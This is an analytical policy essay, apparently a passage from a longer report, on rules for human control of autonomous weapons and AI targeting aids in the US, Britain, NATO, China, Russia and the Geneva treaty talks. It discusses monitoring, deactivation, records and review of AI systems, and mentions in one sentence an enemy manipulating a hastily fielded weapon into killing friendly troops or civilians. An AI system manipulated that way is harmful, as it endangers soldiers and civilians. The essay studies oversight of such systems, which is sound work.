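In the United States, the strictest checks come before anyone uses the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they attack objects and not people. A new gun like the Phalanx would therefore not need the senior review, but a new radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would. Regional commanders must then use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, its approval and its operators' training. American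 forces are therefore required to keep systems to the circumstances that planners anticipated, which the AutoPractices Project only recommends.

The directive gives no figure for a tolerable error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets no deadline. It requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and it has the department's chief tester set standards for collecting data after systems are fielded. Neither its general policy nor its list of duties requires a log of each attack.

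The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. Maven recommended targets for the first day of the war with Iran but does not fire weapons, so it apparently falls outside the directive no matter how heavily staff rely on it.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive's central phrase has no formal definition, and Just Security explains that the vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

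Even senior officers have misread the policy. In February 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The article covers the 2012 version, but the 2023 revision kept the same approach. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the revision does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

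A flexible standard makes sense because a gun that has eight seconds to stop a missile and a drone that hunts trucks near houses should not operate under the same rule. But a commander cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether four seconds per target is enough, and neither can an investigator afterwards. The Pentagon could keep the flexible phrase in the directive and add minimum review times and risk thresholds for each kind of attack, in a secret annex if necessary.

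Practice also falls short of existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages real-time monitoring. The sample is too small to estimate rates for the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. These officials also had few people to ask for help, because the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

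### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

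It requires AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An operator who approves each attack meets this definition. A commander who withdraws a drone after it has hit three farm trucks may also meet it, because the definition does not require the correction to come before the harm.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have issued one privately, since it did not publish its new targeting doctrine and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

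Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the deadline a week after the memorandum. His letter, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians so that the host country restricts American bases or flights. This risk rarely features in the debate. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to work on civilian harm.

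Other orders have meanwhile favoured speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions issued on 28 September for getting anti-drone systems to troops faster. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a central task force. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, and counting delay as a risk is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, a hesitant official has one more reason to approve. Requiring a one-sentence explanation for approvals too would remove that imbalance with little extra work.

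The Pentagon also plans a headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. If it also writes the doctrine for using them, it could set common risk thresholds and log formats, which at present each service would have to devise for itself.

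### The April targeting doctrine

The US joint targeting manual, revised in April 2026, goes further than the directive in describing a future with less human involvement. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the manual states that the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it supplies none. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking.

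Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may accurately describe current practice, but it goes further than Directive 3000.09, which a commander would not violate merely by using an approved autonomous weapon without a human in the loop. The promise also depends on which decisions count as critical. If the critical decision is approving an hour-long search by the weapon, a human can be in the loop without ever seeing the target it hits.

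### What the Senate committee would add

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put much of this policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its provisions. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it;
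- a way to intervene or end its operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Because the repository would include near misses, every unit would learn about faults that one platoon's supervisor caught in time.

Two of these requirements would be hard to meet. An operator cannot manually control a drone that is out of radio contact, so a strict reading of the manual control requirement would rule out many weapons built to resist jamming. A neural network has no written logic to record, so Congress would do better to ask for records of the software version, inputs and outputs.

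The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its categorical prohibition is on AI making the decision to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The bill also makes the Pentagon's chief testing office responsible for checking that systems work as expected, though the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress apparently had not finished the bill in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about its support for the new command.

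### Can a supplier limit military use?

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

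Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A developer may well know more than its customer about how its model fails, and manufacturers of other products also refuse uses they have not tested. The Pentagon can answer that an accountable government, not a company, should decide how its forces fight within the law. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, considers it unresolved who has the authority to set the limits, and argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should set them.

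The memorandum of 5 June strengthened the government's position. Companies must not be able to disable a system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

When a supplier's refusal is written into a contract, the government learns of it before a war and can choose another supplier, whereas a remote off switch could let a company disable the system in the middle of a battle. Banning unapproved changes also helps investigators, because the model that made the recommendation should be the one that testers approved. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot correct it without approval. Contracts therefore need a quick way for suppliers to warn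 commanders, who can then suspend the system.

Anthropic's limit on weapons would not have affected Claude's use within Maven during the Iran campaign, because people gave the orders to attack.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for this. The publication deals much more with how the ministry develops, approves and checks AI than with who may approve a particular attack.

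For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". This may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the system operates. British policy is therefore close to the American directive, but it is more explicit that a person need not watch each attack.

NATO agreed on six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles give allies a common vocabulary, but they set no thresholds and do not specify which rank must give approval.

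| Rules | Risk thresholds | Human intervention | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No figure; an official oversees work on minimum thresholds | "Appropriate" judgment; the weapon breaks off or asks if it cannot keep to its limits | Auditable technology; data collection after fielding |
| Senate committee's draft bill | Tests must show that failures are rare and limited | Supervision, a means of stopping the system, and manual control | Target-selection data and logic; repository of incidents |
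| British policy | Assessment of ethical risk throughout the system's life | Real-time supervision or limits set beforehand | Mainly evidence that the system is dependable |
| NATO principles | None | Appropriate interaction; ability to disengage or deactivate | Traceable methods and sources |

None of these texts specifies what probability of error requires a human check. Governments leave that to rules of engagement and system-specific orders, most of which are secret. An ally with troops near an American drone may therefore know the principle that governs the drone's use but not the confidence score at which it attacks.

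### China and Russia

Chinese and Russian positions on autonomous weapons are known mainly from treaty talks and reveal little about what either country requires of its own commanders.

In a 2022 working paper, China distinguished unacceptable from acceptable autonomous weapons. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: lethality, no human intervention during the whole task, no means of stopping the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and a capacity to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon that people can always stop counts as acceptable. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, which is the natural reading, the category is so narrow that hardly any armed force would want a weapon that falls within it. A loitering munition with a working abort command would fall outside the category, and so might one whose link the enemy has jammed, if an onboard timer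 still ends its search.

Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a binding treaty on these weapons. It accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to choose how. The methods it has listed, such as limits on targets, time and area and the ability to deactivate a system, resemble Western ones. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether other states may hold Russia to these measures. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, operators cannot promptly deactivate it once jamming cuts its link, and control then depends entirely on the limits set before launch.

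### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. The experts reached consensus on the report's "elements for an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, described these elements as a possible basis for negotiations.

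The report followed drafts from 2024 and 2025 that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on targets, duration, area and scale. That wording allows a commander to set limits before launch, as British policy does, and does not require a person to approve each attack. The A News and Human Rights Watch accounts of the final report mention no duty to keep records. The eleven guiding principles that the treaty's members adopted in 2019 call for human responsibility, accountability and risk assessments, but not for records of use. This is a serious omission, because without records nobody can check a state's claim that it exercised judgement.

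The Review Conference that ended on 21 November gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. This was less than most governments wanted. In October, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, and campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. No single state could veto a treaty negotiated through the General Assembly, but the main military powers could decline to join it.

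### The case for approving each attack

Supporters of requiring human approval for each strike can point out that nobody knows before launch who will be near the target. The duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change is easiest to fulfil if a person looks at the specific target and its surroundings before the strike and can refuse. That person may also notice that the software has misidentified the target.

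A rule requiring approval is also easy to understand. A soldier, a commander and a court can tell whether somebody approved an attack, but they could argue for years about whether human involvement was appropriate. If forces accept exceptions for difficult conditions, any enemy with a jammer can create those conditions.

Few organisations ask for individual approval of every attack. The ICRC, as reported by A News, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. These rules would still allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles automatically.

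Opponents reply that approval often becomes a formality, and experiments and the officers' accounts from Gaza support this. Supporters can answer that reviewers should then be given more time and better evidence, because removing them would let through the errors that good reviewers catch.

### The case for limits suited to the context

Advocates of flexible limits base their case on how much the danger varies between missions. In the hypothetical example of the two search areas, a reviewer might catch 90 percent of the munition's errors during six hours over the road. The errors missed would still be 600 times as many as the munition would make in one unreviewed hour over the valley. A law that allowed the reviewed mission and banned the unreviewed one would protect fewer people than choosing the search area carefully.

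Some limits still work when the enemy jams the communications link, and a commander can also require human approval where it is useful. For example, the commander could require approval near houses, accept a veto at sea, and require neither after activation in an empty desert.

This position has a weakness, because the same force usually decides what the context requires and whether it has complied. Commanders also cannot always choose where they attack. When the rocket launchers are on the road rather than in the valley, a force under fire will be tempted to call looser limits appropriate. The position therefore depends on thresholds written down beforehand and on someone outside the unit with the authority to enforce them.

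### The case for relying on existing law

Governments that oppose new binding rules can argue that the law of war already applies to every attack, so an attack that would be unlawful remains so when software chooses the target. The general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution have continued to apply through many changes in technology. A dedicated treaty would have to define an autonomous weapon, but governments have disagreed about that definition for more than a decade, and it could soon be out of date. Just Security expects autonomy to move from single weapons into networks of connected systems, which a treaty about individual weapons might not cover.

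A badly drafted ban could also prohibit a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A state willing to ignore the present rules would probably ignore new ones too, so the ban would restrict only its more law-abiding opponents.

The last argument is too broad, because it would count against every weapons treaty. Existing law also leaves large gaps in practice. It forbids attacks on civilians but does not specify any test, score or record that would show whether a force took feasible precautions with its software. States adopted specific rules to fill similar gaps for mines and blinding lasers. The American government seems to accept the need for such rules in its own policy, since Directive 3000.09 adds detailed requirements to the law of war, but it reportedly resists immediate negotiations on binding international requirements.

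### Facts that would narrow the dispute

Part of the disagreement is moral. A lower error rate will not persuade someone who holds that a machine should never decide to kill a person. But the three camps also make different assumptions about facts that nobody has measured well.

States disagree about how many mistaken attacks a human reviewer would stop. If trained soldiers with adequate time catch 80 percent of errors and wrongly block few lawful attacks, a general requirement for human approval would save many lives. If they catch 5 percent, the requirement has little practical benefit, and the main argument for it is accountability. Exercises with civilian vehicles deliberately placed among the targets would show which figure is closer.

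States also disagree about how well users can predict what an autonomous weapon will do. Limits set in advance work if planners can forecast who will enter an area and the weapon behaves there as it did in tests. The ICRC doubts that users can reliably predict and limit the effects of these weapons. A force that believes it can do so should be willing to check its forecasts against later surveillance.

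How much a requirement for human approval limits a force depends on how often approval is impossible. If jamming or speed prevents approval in 2 of every 100 attacks, a strict rule with an exemption for missile defence would have little effect on the force's ability to fight, but if they prevent it in 60, the rule would take away much of that ability. Neither side in the war in Ukraine publishes how often this happens.

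Governments could test whether existing law gives enough guidance by giving the road order and the valley order to legal advisers from ten countries, with the same data and no chance to confer. If all ten approved the valley order and rejected the road order, the present rules would look adequate for such cases. A five-to-five split on the road order would show that states that promise to obey the same law disagree on what it permits.

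The value of any new rule depends on whether outsiders can tell who follows it. In the next two years, governments could agree on a common format for recording changes of operating mode, before they settle how much human control to require.
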